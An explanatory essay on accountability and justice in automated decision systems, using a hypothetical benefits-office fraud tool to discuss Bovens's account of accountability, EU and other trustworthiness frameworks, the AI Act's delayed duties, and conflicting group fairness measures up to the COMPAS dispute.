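# Accountability and justice as conditions of trustworthy automated decision systems

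## Automated decisions, accountability and justice: the basic ideas

An automated decision system is software that makes or substantially shapes decisions about people. Welfare agencies use such systems to choose which claims to check, banks to score loan applicants, employers to sort job applications, police forces to rank people or places by risk, and delivery platforms to assign work. Governments and companies have written many frameworks for "trustworthy" systems of this kind, and these often set two conditions: someone must answer for what the system does, and the system must treat people justly.

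Hardly anyone objects to requiring accountability and justice, partly because both words are vague. An office can publish its software and call that accountability, or spread its mistakes evenly across the population and call that justice. Neither may help the person whose payment it wrongly stopped. Judging such claims requires a few distinctions that people rarely make in everyday conversation.

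### What counts as an automated decision system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The word "assists" extends the definition to systems that never make the final decision.

That definition includes systems that don't use artificial intelligence. The simplest systems apply fixed rules, like a clerk's checklist turned into code. Such a system might add two points if a claimant has moved house twice in a year, add one for a late form, and refer the claim for checking if the total reaches five. Anyone with the checklist can work out the result by hand. A machine-learned score replaces the checklist with a formula that software derives from past cases. Developers collect old files whose outcome they know, and a learning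 program searches for the combination of details that best separates one outcome from the other. The resulting model gives each new file a number. People choose the old files and the outcome to predict, but the program sets how much each detail weighs. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can take in a CV or an application letter as ordinary text and return a summary, a rating or a recommendation. An employer's instructions to the model may fit on one page, but much of what determines the rating lies in numbers that the model acquired in training, which nobody can read as a list of criteria.

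The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers this whole range. Its examples include estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent, filtering job candidates with a résumé-screening tool, and summarising a client's information for the officer who will decide on eligibility. Even a summary can affect the decision, because an officer who reads nothing else relies only on the information it includes.

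*Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* (Richardson, 2022) defines a government automated decision system as a process that uses computation to aid or replace decisions that affect people's opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety. A spreadsheet can meet this definition, and so can a paper form with a scoring formula. Richardson thinks people overlook such systems because news coverage has led them to expect robots. She argues against defining the systems by technique, because laws that list "linear regression" or "neural networks" assume that judges, officials and the public know what the terms mean, and the lists become outdated as methods change.

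Some definitions exclude simple systems. The Government of Canada leaves out software that merely applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similar approach to a business whose payment system rejects certain cards: a person made the decision when setting the rule, and the machine only carries it out. This is a sensible way to settle which legal duties apply, but it is less help to a claimant who loses money under an undisputed rule because the office recorded their date of birth wrongly. *What's in a Name?*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, notes that a less complex system is not necessarily less capable of harm. The wider sense, in which any software counts if it makes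 or substantially shapes a decision about a person, covers that claimant's case.

### A benefits office and its fraud tool

Imagine an office that pays benefits to people on low incomes. Some claims are fraudulent, and the office has too few investigators to check every claim, so it buys a tool from a software company. The tool takes the details of each claim, such as declared earnings, household size and changes of address, and returns a score meant to reflect how likely the claim is to be fraudulent. It flags every claim that scores above a cut-off. An investigator then reviews each flagged claim and either clears it or ends it. During the review, the investigator may ask the claimant for documents and may suspend payment.

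The company that developed and supplies the system is the provider. The office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to decide about people. The claimant is the affected person. She never uses the tool and may not know that it exists. Suppose she works irregular hours and her earnings vary from month to month, and the tool flags her for this although she has declared all her income.

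Whether a machine or a person decided about her depends more on the office's routine than on the software. If the investigator reads her file, weighs the score against everything else and only then suspends payment, the decision is partly automated. If payment stops as soon as her score passes the cut-off, the suspension is fully automated, even if an investigator studies the file carefully two weeks later.

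British law makes roughly this distinction. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is "solely" automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the organisation must inform the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Under the ICO's draft guidance, human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer can influence the result and has the authority to change it, understands the system's logic and limits, takes the relevant facts into account, and does all this before the decision takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because some cases would go through unchecked. So if an investigator has formal authority but approves every flag within seconds, the office's process is still solely automated in law.

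It also helps to distinguish the score from the decision. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of an insurer that infers from drivers' social media posts how safely they drive. The risk score is a profile of the driver, and the insurer makes a decision when it uses that score to set the premium. At the benefits office, one score may likewise lead to several separate decisions, to investigate, suspend or end the claim. Anyone who wants to know how much of the process the office has automated has to ask about each decision.

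Partly automated systems deserve scrutiny too. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) argues that software that only calculates risk scores for criminal justice may deserve more attention than software that translates company news with no human involved. Canada's directive also applies to partial automation. Describing a human as having the final say tends to hide the decisions a tool makes alone. In the benefits office, investigators look at the claims that the tool flags, but nobody reviews the claims it passes over, so the tool alone settles those.

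### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work. The investigator relies on the tool when she spends her morning on the files it flagged and leaves the rest. The claimant relies on the office for her rent, whatever she thinks of the office, because she has nowhere else to go.

Trust is an attitude, and a person can rely on something without trusting it. Philosophers often distinguish the two by how people react when the thing fails. A person who trusted it feels wronged, while one who merely relied on it is disappointed and makes other arrangements if she can. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make trusting something warranted.

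People can trust a system that is not trustworthy, or distrust one that is. An investigator may trust a tool because it served her well for years, although its scores have been getting worse since the benefit rules changed. Claimants may distrust a sound tool because they have read about a bad one elsewhere. A publicity campaign could raise trust in the office's tool without changing its code or any procedure, so a survey of public confidence is poor evidence that a system is trustworthy.

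It is also unclear what exactly the claimant is supposed to trust. Software can be dependable, but it cannot owe her an apology or put her rent right, so whether her trust is warranted depends on the office and the provider as well as the program. In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) place accountability at the start of a chain that ends in trust. If people can find out what went wrong and who should answer for it, they can prevent it from happening again, and those who might have to answer have a reason to take care in the first place. Fewer harms may then lead to more trust. On this account, trust results from better conduct, and an organisation that aims at trust directly skips the conduct that would justify it.

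### Accountability as a relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens (2007) calls accountability "one of those golden concepts that no one can be against". He means this as a criticism, because people use the word for openness, fairness, efficiency, integrity and much else, which makes it impossible to establish whether a given organisation is accountable.

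Bovens's later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), distinguishes two uses of the word. Accountability can be a virtue, in which case calling an office accountable commends it as open, fair and responsible. It can also be a mechanism through which one party can hold another to account, whether or not either is virtuous. Standards for the virtue vary with role, country and political outlook, but one can check whether the mechanism exists by using Bovens's definition.

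Accountability requires an actor, which can be a person or an organisation, and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist. In the example, the actor is the benefits office, and we can take the forum to be the national audit office. The forum need not be the actor's boss, and courts usually are not. The actor must be obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. If the director of the benefits office can decline the auditors' invitation without penalty, there is no accountability, even if she chooses to be forthcoming. The forum must be able to ask questions. If the director reports that the tool saves investigators' time, the auditors can ask how many of the flagged claimants had done nothing wrong, and why the office suspends payment before anyone has looked at the case. The forum must also be able to pass judgement. The auditors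 may find the cut-off reasonable but the automatic suspensions indefensible. Finally, the actor may face consequences.

People have disputed whether accountability requires that last element, the possibility of consequences, or only reporting, debate and judgement. Bovens argues that it is required because it separates being held to account from merely supplying information. The office need not actually suffer any consequences, as long as it could. The consequences need not be legal penalties, since a ruined reputation counts, and the forum need not impose them itself. Auditors can rarely compel an agency to do anything, but parliament reads their findings and can press the minister, who can press the director.

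Accountability in this sense means that an actor answers for what it has already done. Bovens therefore distinguishes it from consultation. If the office had asked claimants' associations for their views before buying the tool, that might have improved the tool, but nobody would yet have answered for anything. The prospect of having to answer can still affect what an actor does beforehand. A director who expects awkward questions about suspensions may change the procedure before anyone asks.

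A claim that a system is accountable is incomplete until it specifies four things, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) list in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. Each makes a difference to the benefits office. A court will ask whether a suspension was lawful, an auditor will ask whether the tool was worth its price, and an office that satisfies one may fail the other. Deciding who is accountable is harder still, because the provider built the tool but the office stopped the payments. That division of labour is one of several barriers to finding anyone who can answer. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* warns that if the public can demand answers from the administrator but not from the developer, it has answerability in form only. For example, when a claimant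 asks why she scored so high, the office can truthfully reply that it does not know, while the company has no obligation to reply to her.

### Why transparency is not enough

Suppose the benefits office publishes everything about the tool: the source code, the details that go into the score, the cut-off, and a yearly count of flags. This transparency is worth having, but it gives the public no way to question the office. The claimant with the irregular hours can download the code and, if she is a programmer, may even work out that her fluctuating earnings raised her score. But nobody at the office has a duty to reply to her, nobody outside it has the job of deciding whether she is right, and nothing has to change if she is.

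A forum is missing, and Bovens makes the same point more generally when he says that transparency does not necessarily involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. Williams and colleagues treat transparency as a starting point, information that an organisation releases before anyone asks for it. The same published code becomes useful once there is an ombudsman who can demand the claimant's file, question the investigator, and report the office to parliament if it ignores the findings, because the ombudsman can then confront the office with the code.

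The office could also be accountable without publishing anything, if it opened its files, its contract and the tool itself to auditors who could question it and whose conclusions carried weight. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* calls this indirect public accountability, as opposed to direct public accountability, which works through public disclosure. Accountability still requires some transparency, because a forum needs information to judge the office, but that information need not reach everyone. The public must then rely on the auditors, and may reasonably ask who holds them accountable.

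### Three kinds of justice

Accountability does not specify the standard by which the forum judges. An audit office concerned only with money could question the benefits office thoroughly every year and never ask about innocent people under investigation. Justice supplies different standards, which the Atlantic Council's *Getting from commitment to content in AI and data ethics* (2021) traces to people's equal worth and political standing. It separates principles about a system's outcomes from principles about its processes. Correcting what has already gone wrong is a further matter.

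Distributive justice is fairness in who receives benefits, burdens and errors. The office would owe claimants a flagging method that does not, without good reason, expose some groups to more investigations and mistakes than others.

Procedural justice is fairness in how the office reaches a decision. It would require the office to give the claimant notice that her payment is at risk, reasons she can understand, and a hearing before someone who can change the outcome.

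Corrective justice means repairing a wrong. If the office stopped her payment by mistake, it would owe her the missing money and some remedy for what the gap caused, such as the charges on her overdue rent.

An office can do well on one of these and badly on another. If it scrapped the tool and chose claims for investigation by lottery, no group could complain about its share of the flags, but a claimant who lost her money without a hearing would still have a grievance. Giving every flagged claimant a patient hearing would not excuse a tool that kept sending investigators to the same few streets. Repaying one claimant in full does not protect the next from the same mistake.

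How much each kind of justice requires depends on what is at stake. According to Canada's directive, the law requires more procedural fairness the more a decision affects a person's rights and interests, so requesting a missing document requires less formal procedure than ending a claim. Principles can also conflict within a single kind of justice. One cut-off for all claimants treats everyone the same, while a gentler procedure for those whom a suspension would make homeless gives priority to the worst off, and either could reasonably be called the just distribution. The Atlantic Council expects such conflicts and thinks no general formula will settle them. It adds that justice may sometimes require not using software at all. In its example, a society might have good reason to keep trial by jury even if a program could tell the guilty from the innocent more accurately.

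## Why accountability and justice are counted as conditions of trustworthiness

Much of Europe's vocabulary for trustworthy systems comes from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). A group of outside experts appointed by the Commission published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text in April 2019. They defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and derived accountability from fairness. That link is less obvious than it sounds, since an organisation can answer fully for its conduct and still treat people badly.

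### From four principles to seven requirements

The experts drew four principles from the fundamental rights in the EU's treaties: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people can get an explanation of what a system does and why. Because a principle such as "prevent harm" gives developers little practical guidance, the group turned the four into seven requirements. People should keep control over a system and oversee it. The system should be safe and technically sound, respect privacy in its handling of data, and be transparent. Under the heading "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", it should avoid unfair bias and be open to everyone. It should also benefit society and the environment, and someone should be accountable for it.

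Most of the seven requirements clearly follow from a principle. Human oversight follows from autonomy, transparency from explicability, and safety and privacy from prevention of harm. Accountability has no principle of its own. The experts linked it to fairness, which they divided into a substantive and a procedural side. Substantive fairness means a just distribution of benefits and burdens, and freedom from unfair bias and discrimination. Procedural fairness means that people can contest a decision and obtain effective redress. But a claimant can't contest a decision unless she can find out who answers for it and how they reached it, so procedural fairness requires an identifiable organisation that has to explain its decisions.

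The experts include four things under accountability. The first is auditability, which means that others can assess the algorithms, data and design process, though the company need not publish its trade secrets. Second, people who report harm, inside or outside the organisation, need protection from reprisals, and the organisation has to respond to their reports. Third, when two requirements conflict, the organisation should settle the trade-off openly and record its reasons. If no ethically acceptable compromise exists, it should not go ahead with the system in that form. Fourth, people need an accessible way to obtain redress.

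This arrangement splits justice across two headings. The fairness requirement mainly covers bias, access for people with disabilities, and consultation with the people a system affects. The accountability requirement covers contesting decisions and repairing wrongs. A benefits office that read only the fairness requirement could conclude that it had treated people justly once its tool flagged every group at a reasonable rate.

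According to *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, rules of procedure tend to reflect a particular moral position, even though they can look neutral because they demand only such things as consistency and impartiality. Suppose a benefits office gives every flagged claimant ten days to send in documents. The rule is consistent, but it assumes that a claimant in hospital should bear the consequences of being there, and someone has to defend that assumption on moral grounds.

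In July 2020 the group added a checklist that developers and deployers can use to assess themselves against the seven requirements. A conscientious office may learn a good deal from it, but completing it does not amount to accountability in Bovens's sense, because no outsider questions the answers.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "accountable and transparent" and "fair, with harmful bias managed" among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). As the word "managed" suggests, NIST treats bias as a risk that an organisation keeps within bounds. The framework recommends that organisations let people appeal, but it is voluntary and gives nobody the right to do so.

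The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its *AI Principles* in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The principles place fairness under respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. They make "AI actors", the people and organisations that develop or operate systems, accountable according to their roles. This wording avoids a puzzle in the NIST list, which describes the system itself as "accountable" even though no court or auditor can summon a system to explain itself.

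### Evidence that reliance is warranted

These documents contain more lists than arguments. At least three arguments could support the lists, and they do not establish the same thing. One starts from what people can know:

1. A person is justified in relying on a system only if she has good evidence of how it performs.
2. The provider and the deployer hold most of that evidence, and they have reasons to keep the unfavourable part to themselves.
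3. A forum that can demand the evidence and ask questions about it can bring out what they would have kept back.
4. So justified reliance on such a system requires accountability.

The European Commission makes a similar argument on its *AI Act* page, which introduces the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Often nobody can find out why a system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the system unfairly disadvantaged someone who applied for a job or a benefit. The second premise has a commercial explanation. As Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a company that sells a system loses money by publicizing its weaknesses, so buyers should not expect the company to volunteer them.

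Questioning can reveal errors that an office's own report leaves out. In a hypothetical year, the benefits office's tool checks 10,000 claims and flags 500, and investigators find fraud in 100 of those. The office reports 100 frauds caught. An auditor points out that the other 400 flagged people had done nothing wrong. She also has investigators check a random 200 of the 9,500 unflagged claims, which nobody had examined. They find four frauds, or 2 per cent, which suggests that the tool missed about 190. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 50 to 480, but the office previously had no estimate.

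Her questions also led to evidence in the tool's favour. If about 290 of the 10,000 claims were fraudulent, a random check would find fraud about 3 times in 100, while the tool's flags are right 20 times in 100. Both sides can now use the same numbers to argue about whether that justifies investigating 400 innocent people.

The conclusion is still too strong, because good evidence about a system can come from sources other than accountability. Anyone can test a fixed-rule checklist printed on one sheet of paper, and university researchers sometimes examine a system without any power to question its owner. The argument also concerns reliance on a system rather than the system's own merits, since a sound tool is still sound if nobody has ever inspected it. Accountability is therefore the usual way to find out whether trust is warranted in complex systems that organisations keep to themselves,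 but making a system deserve trust is a separate task.

### A reason to behave well

The argument from incentives does concern that task:

1. When the costs of an error fall on other people, those who run a system have less reason to prevent it.
2. If they expect to answer for errors and may suffer consequences, part of the cost comes back to them.
3. So accountable operators will take more care, and their systems will deserve more trust.

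This is the step that connects accountability to better conduct in Williams and colleagues' argument. How far it holds depends on how the cost of acting well compares with the likelihood and cost of being caught, which statements of principle rarely calculate. Suppose that a manual check before each suspension would cost the office €40,000 a year, that an audit has a one in ten chance of exposing the missing check, and that exposure would cost the office €200,000. The expected cost of exposure is €20,000, so a director who considers only her budget, and not the harm to claimants, leaves the check out. If more frequent audits raise the chance to three in ten, the expected cost is €60,000 and the check is cheaper. Directors also have consciences and careers to consider, so the example overstates the role of money. But it shows that a forum with the right powers may change nothing if it hardly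 ever uses them.

More scrutiny can also create the wrong incentives. If parliament and the newspapers ask only about fraud that got through, the safest course for the director is to lower the cut-off and flag more people. She would be thoroughly accountable, but innocent claimants would be worse off. Or she may focus on whatever auditors can easily inspect. Mehrotra and colleagues warn that an emphasis on compliance can reward organisations for meeting procedural requirements while the underlying problems remain, though they add that a compliance deadline is often what secures a budget for the work. So the incentive argument supports accountability in general much less strongly than it supports accountability to a forum that asks how affected people are treated.

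### People who cannot opt out

Both arguments so far make accountability a means to something else. Justice enters more directly in an argument about what deserving trust consists of:

1. An organisation deserves a person's trust only if it gives proper weight to her interests, however well its equipment works.
2. A person who can't opt out can't protect her interests by leaving, and her continued dealings with the organisation do not show that she accepts its terms.
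3. For such a person, proper weight means just treatment: a fair share of burdens and errors, a hearing, and repair when something goes wrong.
4. So an organisation that treats her unjustly does not deserve her trust, even if its system is accurate.

*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health insurer that uses a score of future illness to raise a customer's premium or refuse her cover. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets every requirement one could list. The customer may still reasonably distrust it, because the insurer earns more if the score overstates her risk or because she thinks no machine should make such an important decision, and the certification addresses neither concern.

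Someone could reject the first premise and hold the narrower view that trustworthiness is always relative to a job, but they would still have to count justice as a condition of it when the claimant is the one relying. On this view, the fraud tool is trustworthy if it finds fraud well, whatever else is wrong with the office. This is coherent, and it may be enough for an investigator who only wants to know which files to open first. The claimant, however, relies on the office to pay her what the law entitles her to, not on the tool to find fraud, and stopping her money without a hearing is an ordinary failure to do that job.

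The argument does leave open which treatment is just, and people who accept every premise can still disagree about where to put the cut-off.

The second premise may imply that it makes no sense to expect affected people to trust the system, which advocates of trustworthy AI may not welcome. Paaßen and colleagues borrow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk, a possible harm that follows from one's own decision, and danger, which comes from outside. The office that adopts the tool takes a risk, but the claimant faces a danger because the decision was not hers. Luhmann thought trust belongs only with risk, which would exclude the claimant. If he is right, an office should not present justice as a way to win claimants' trust. It owes a claimant the same hearing even if she never trusts the system.

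### What makes a decision seem fair

Experiments can test whether just procedures make people feel fairly treated. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to judge automated loan decisions in a hypothetical scenario. They varied whether applicants received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the process and whether applicants could contest the outcome. Explanations made participants more likely to think the applicant was adequately informed, and the chance to contest the outcome made them more likely to think the procedure was fair. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

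That last result is awkward for policy, which relies heavily on human oversight, but failing to detect an effect among 267 people does not show that there is none, and nobody in the study had lost a real loan. The experiment also measured only how fair the process seemed. An appeals form would presumably raise those ratings whether or not anybody read the appeals. A bank could use such results to design a procedure that merely reassures applicants, and it might get similar ratings to one that protects them.

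### Objections to calling systems trustworthy

Some critics accept the demands for accountability and justice but reject the word "trustworthy". Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that full trust requires someone who can have feelings towards the person trusting them or bear responsibility for letting that person down. Software can do neither, so people can only rely on it. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU's expert group, called trustworthy AI a marketing narrative in a newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), and wrote that only humans can be trustworthy. The practical worry is that people who are told to trust the software may overlook the company behind it.

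Defenders have two replies. The first is to define trustworthiness so that an artefact can have it. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) defines it as the capabilities a system must maintain to function correctly where people use it. This definition is coherent but covers little of what the claimant needs from the office. The second reply is that "trustworthy system" is shorthand. The expert group itself wrote that trustworthiness concerns all the people and processes around a system as well as the technology. This reply seems better, though it concedes most of what Ryan and Metzinger want. It also supports the case for accountability, since people and organisations, unlike software, can answer for what they do. A reader can test whether a policy document uses the shorthand soundly by replacing "trustworthy system" with "an organisation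 that deserves trust in how it uses the system" and checking that each sentence still makes sense.

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) object that EU legislators equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. An official may reasonably decide that a fraud tool's remaining error rate is acceptable given its benefits, but the people who suffer the errors took no part in that judgement and may have good reasons to reject it. The Commission invites the criticism by promising on its page about the Act that the law "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". A law can limit risk and punish those who exceed the limits, but it can't settle whether a particular claimant's trust in a particular office is warranted. In the legislators' defence, a regulator has to draw a line somewhere, and "acceptable risk" is something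 an inspector can check. The objection would lose most of its force if they had claimed only to draw such a line.

During the consultation on the 2018 draft, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch objected to the whole approach in a response that Loi titled *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*. The experts made many revisions after the consultation but kept the framework, so they did not resolve this objection.

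Paaßen and colleagues go further and defend distrust. They use "healthy distrust" to mean a wary attitude, partly reasoned and partly felt, towards a particular use of a system in a particular setting. They consider it appropriate when relying on the system conflicts with a person's autonomy or legitimate interests. It can coexist with trust, because someone may trust a system with the task it was built for and distrust it for other tasks. It may also be necessary for human review, because a reviewer who never suspects an error has no reason to intervene.

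Paaßen and colleagues raise several difficulties for their own proposal. Distrust needs a basis, such as a doctor's experience with a diagnosis that the software gets wrong, and not everyone has one. Those who do may be unable to act on their distrust, because a workplace rule obliges them to follow the software or because they need the benefit. Widespread wariness could also delay useful systems, but they answer that past cases of discrimination and surveillance justify taking time to deliberate. That is fair for a new and untested use, but it doesn't explain how to tell when distrust has stopped being healthy. The difficulty about acting on distrust seems more serious, because distrust doesn't protect a claimant who has no one to complain to. Paaßen and colleagues concede that this difficulty calls for institutions and regulation.

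### What researchers measure

Trustworthiness can guide policy only if someone can tell which systems have it. Mehrotra and colleagues examined how far research had progressed at AIES and FAccT, two conferences central to AI ethics. They searched the proceedings from 2018 to 2025 for the word "trustworthiness" and found 241 papers. After excluding six extended abstracts, they screened the remaining 235 and kept the 43 that contributed to understanding a system's trustworthiness.

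Transparency came up in 21 of the 43 papers and accountability in 12. Safety and reliability came up in only three each, which is odd because most people would associate trustworthiness first with a system that works. In 34 papers, the researchers made no explicit attempt to verify or validate what they had measured. Of the nine that did, five used surveys. Mehrotra and colleagues also found that researchers in the field tend to confuse trust with trustworthiness. For instance, some studies count how often participants agree with a system's answer, but a high count may mean either that the system is good or that people follow it too readily.

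Twenty of the papers looked at trust from the position of a system's users and twelve from that of citizens. The most common kind of study would therefore leave out someone flagged by a fraud tool, who is not its user. The review's search missed any paper on audits or discrimination that never used the word "trustworthiness", so the review is good evidence about research under that label but weaker evidence about research on accountability and justice.

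### From principles to duties

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, made part of this binding. Its preamble refers to the seven requirements of 2019 as non-binding principles, while its articles impose duties on providers and deployers, with fines for breaches. The Act sorts systems into four levels of risk. It bans some practices, including social scoring and certain predictions that an individual will commit a crime. The main duties apply to high-risk systems and cover areas such as risk management, data quality, records and human oversight. Limited-risk systems are subject to disclosure duties, and most others have few duties or none.

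The Act treats the uses it lists as high-risk, such as sorting CVs, scoring credit applicants and deciding who receives or loses public benefits. It also treats AI as high-risk when it is built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as software in a surgical robot. The Act applies only to AI, so a benefits office that replaced its learned model with a fixed checklist written by its own staff would probably not be subject to these duties, though the claimant might notice no difference.

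The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Those for the listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into products to 2 August 2028. These are delays of 16 and 12 months respectively, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. The regulation resulted from a package of amendments that the Commission published on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

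Accounts differ on when the EU adopted the amendment, partly because such a law has several dates. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, which in EU practice is the day it was signed, after the votes in Parliament and Council. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had been slow to set up the responsible national authorities. Some of the forums to which providers and deployers were supposed to answer therefore did not exist in time. The amendment also loosened one duty already in force, although the online guide states that it rolled back none. Since February 2025, organisations had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently well. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee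 any particular level of it.

Systems already in use get even more time. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the Act will apply to it only once someone significantly changes its design, and the provider may keep selling the unchanged model. People may well dispute how much retraining counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged, but a credit model that a bank introduces in 2027 has no final deadline. A benefits office that introduces a fraud tool in the same year could use it for about three years before these duties apply, although data protection and equality law bind the office throughout.

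## Measuring whether decisions are fairly distributed

A benefits office checking whether its fraud tool treats groups of claimants equally has to choose what to measure. It could compare how many people the tool flags in each group, how often the flags are right, or how often innocent people get flagged. A tool can pass one of these tests perfectly and fail another badly, and in most realistic cases it has to fail at least one.

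### Four measures of fairness

Suppose the office has replaced its old tool with a better one and wants to compare two groups, A and B, with 1,000 claimants each. In group A, 200 people have made a fraudulent claim, a base rate of 20 per cent. In group B, 100 people have, a base rate of 10 per cent. In both groups the tool catches 75 per cent of the fraud, and 60 per cent of its flags are right. It therefore flags 250 people in A, 100 of them wrongly, and 125 people in B, 50 of them wrongly.

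| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ all claimants | 25% | 12.5% |
| Precision | rightly flagged ÷ flagged | 60% | 60% |
| True positive rate | rightly flagged ÷ all fraudulent | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all innocent | 12.5% | 5.6% |

Equal selection rates require the tool to flag the same share of each group, but it flags people in A at twice the rate of people in B. Equal precision requires the same share of flagged people in each group to be guilty, and the tool meets this criterion. Equal error rates require both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to match. The tool fails this criterion because, although it catches guilty people at the same rate in both groups, an innocent person in A is more than twice as likely to be investigated as one in B.

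Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), requiring that D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for any two people x and y. The distance d(x, y) is how much the two people differ in ways that matter for the task. Mx and My are the chances of each outcome that the system gives them, and D is the difference between those chances. If two claimants are 0.1 apart, their chances of being flagged may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

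An ordinary cut-off breaks this rule. If the tool flags every score above 0.56, a claimant who scores 0.561 will be flagged and one who scores 0.559 will not, although their claims may be nearly identical. To comply, the office would have to make the probability of a flag rise gradually with the score, so chance would decide which claimants near the cut-off are flagged.

The harder problem is defining the distance between two people, meaning how similar they are. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), whoever sets the policy has to define it, and people who count as similar for one purpose may not for another. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) raises the same difficulty. For example, two claimants may have earned the same amount last year, one on a salary and the other in irregular shifts. Someone has to decide whether they are alike before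 the formula can protect either of them.

### Why the group measures conflict

The gap in false positive rates follows from the other numbers. Let p be a group's base rate and N its size. The group contains pN fraudulent claims, and the tool catches a share of them equal to the true positive rate, TPR. At 60 per cent precision, every three rightly flagged people come with two wrongly flagged ones, so the number of wrongly flagged people is the number rightly flagged times (1 − precision) ÷ precision. Dividing by the (1 − p)N innocent people gives the false positive rate:

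FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × TPR

The false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 12.5 per cent, for group A and 0.111 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 5.6 per cent, for group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to show that if two groups have different base rates and a tool is equally precise in both, its error rates can't all be equal. In the example, the last two factors are the same for both groups, so the false positive rates must differ by a factor of 2.25, whatever the shared precision and true positive rate are.

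The office can choose which equality to give up. If it keeps precision at 60 per cent and lowers A's false positive rate to 5.6 per cent, the tool can catch only a third of the fraud in A, missing 133 cases instead of 50. Or the provider might build a tool that catches 75 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flags 8 per cent of innocent people in each group. A flag would then be right 70 per cent of the time in A and 51 per cent in B, and an investigator who knew this would have a reason to treat the same flag differently in each group.

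Equal selection rates would be harder still. If the office divided its 375 investigations evenly, at least 187 would fall in group B, which has only 100 fraudulent claims. The office would then have to investigate at least 87 innocent people, even if its tool were flawless.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, because the first factor is then the same for both groups. It also disappears if every flag is right, because both false positive rates are then zero, or if the tool catches nobody, which makes it useless. Otherwise, a tool can get much better and still have unequal false positive rates. At 90 per cent precision, the rates would be 2.1 and 0.9 per cent. The ratio would still be 2.25, but the gap would shrink from about seven percentage points to about one, which matters a good deal to the innocent people in A.

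Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before any cut-off is applied. They considered three conditions. The first, calibration, is that a score of 0.3 means a 30 per cent probability of guilt in each group. The second is that innocent people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that guilty people do too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is approximately true. The proof makes no assumption about who or what produces the scores, so an office can't avoid the problem by giving the scoring back to its investigators.

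### The dispute over COMPAS

These results came out of a public argument about COMPAS, a Northpointe product used in American courts to score criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an analysis of scores from Broward County, Florida, which it had obtained through a public records request. ProPublica counted scores of 5 or more as higher risk and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. Among those who were not, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were, it had rated 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk.

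Northpointe replied that the tool was equally, or almost equally, precise for both groups. ProPublica's own tables support this. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63 per cent of the black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants reoffended. ProPublica accepted that the tool might look unbiased to the judges who use it, but replied that it looks very different to a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal.

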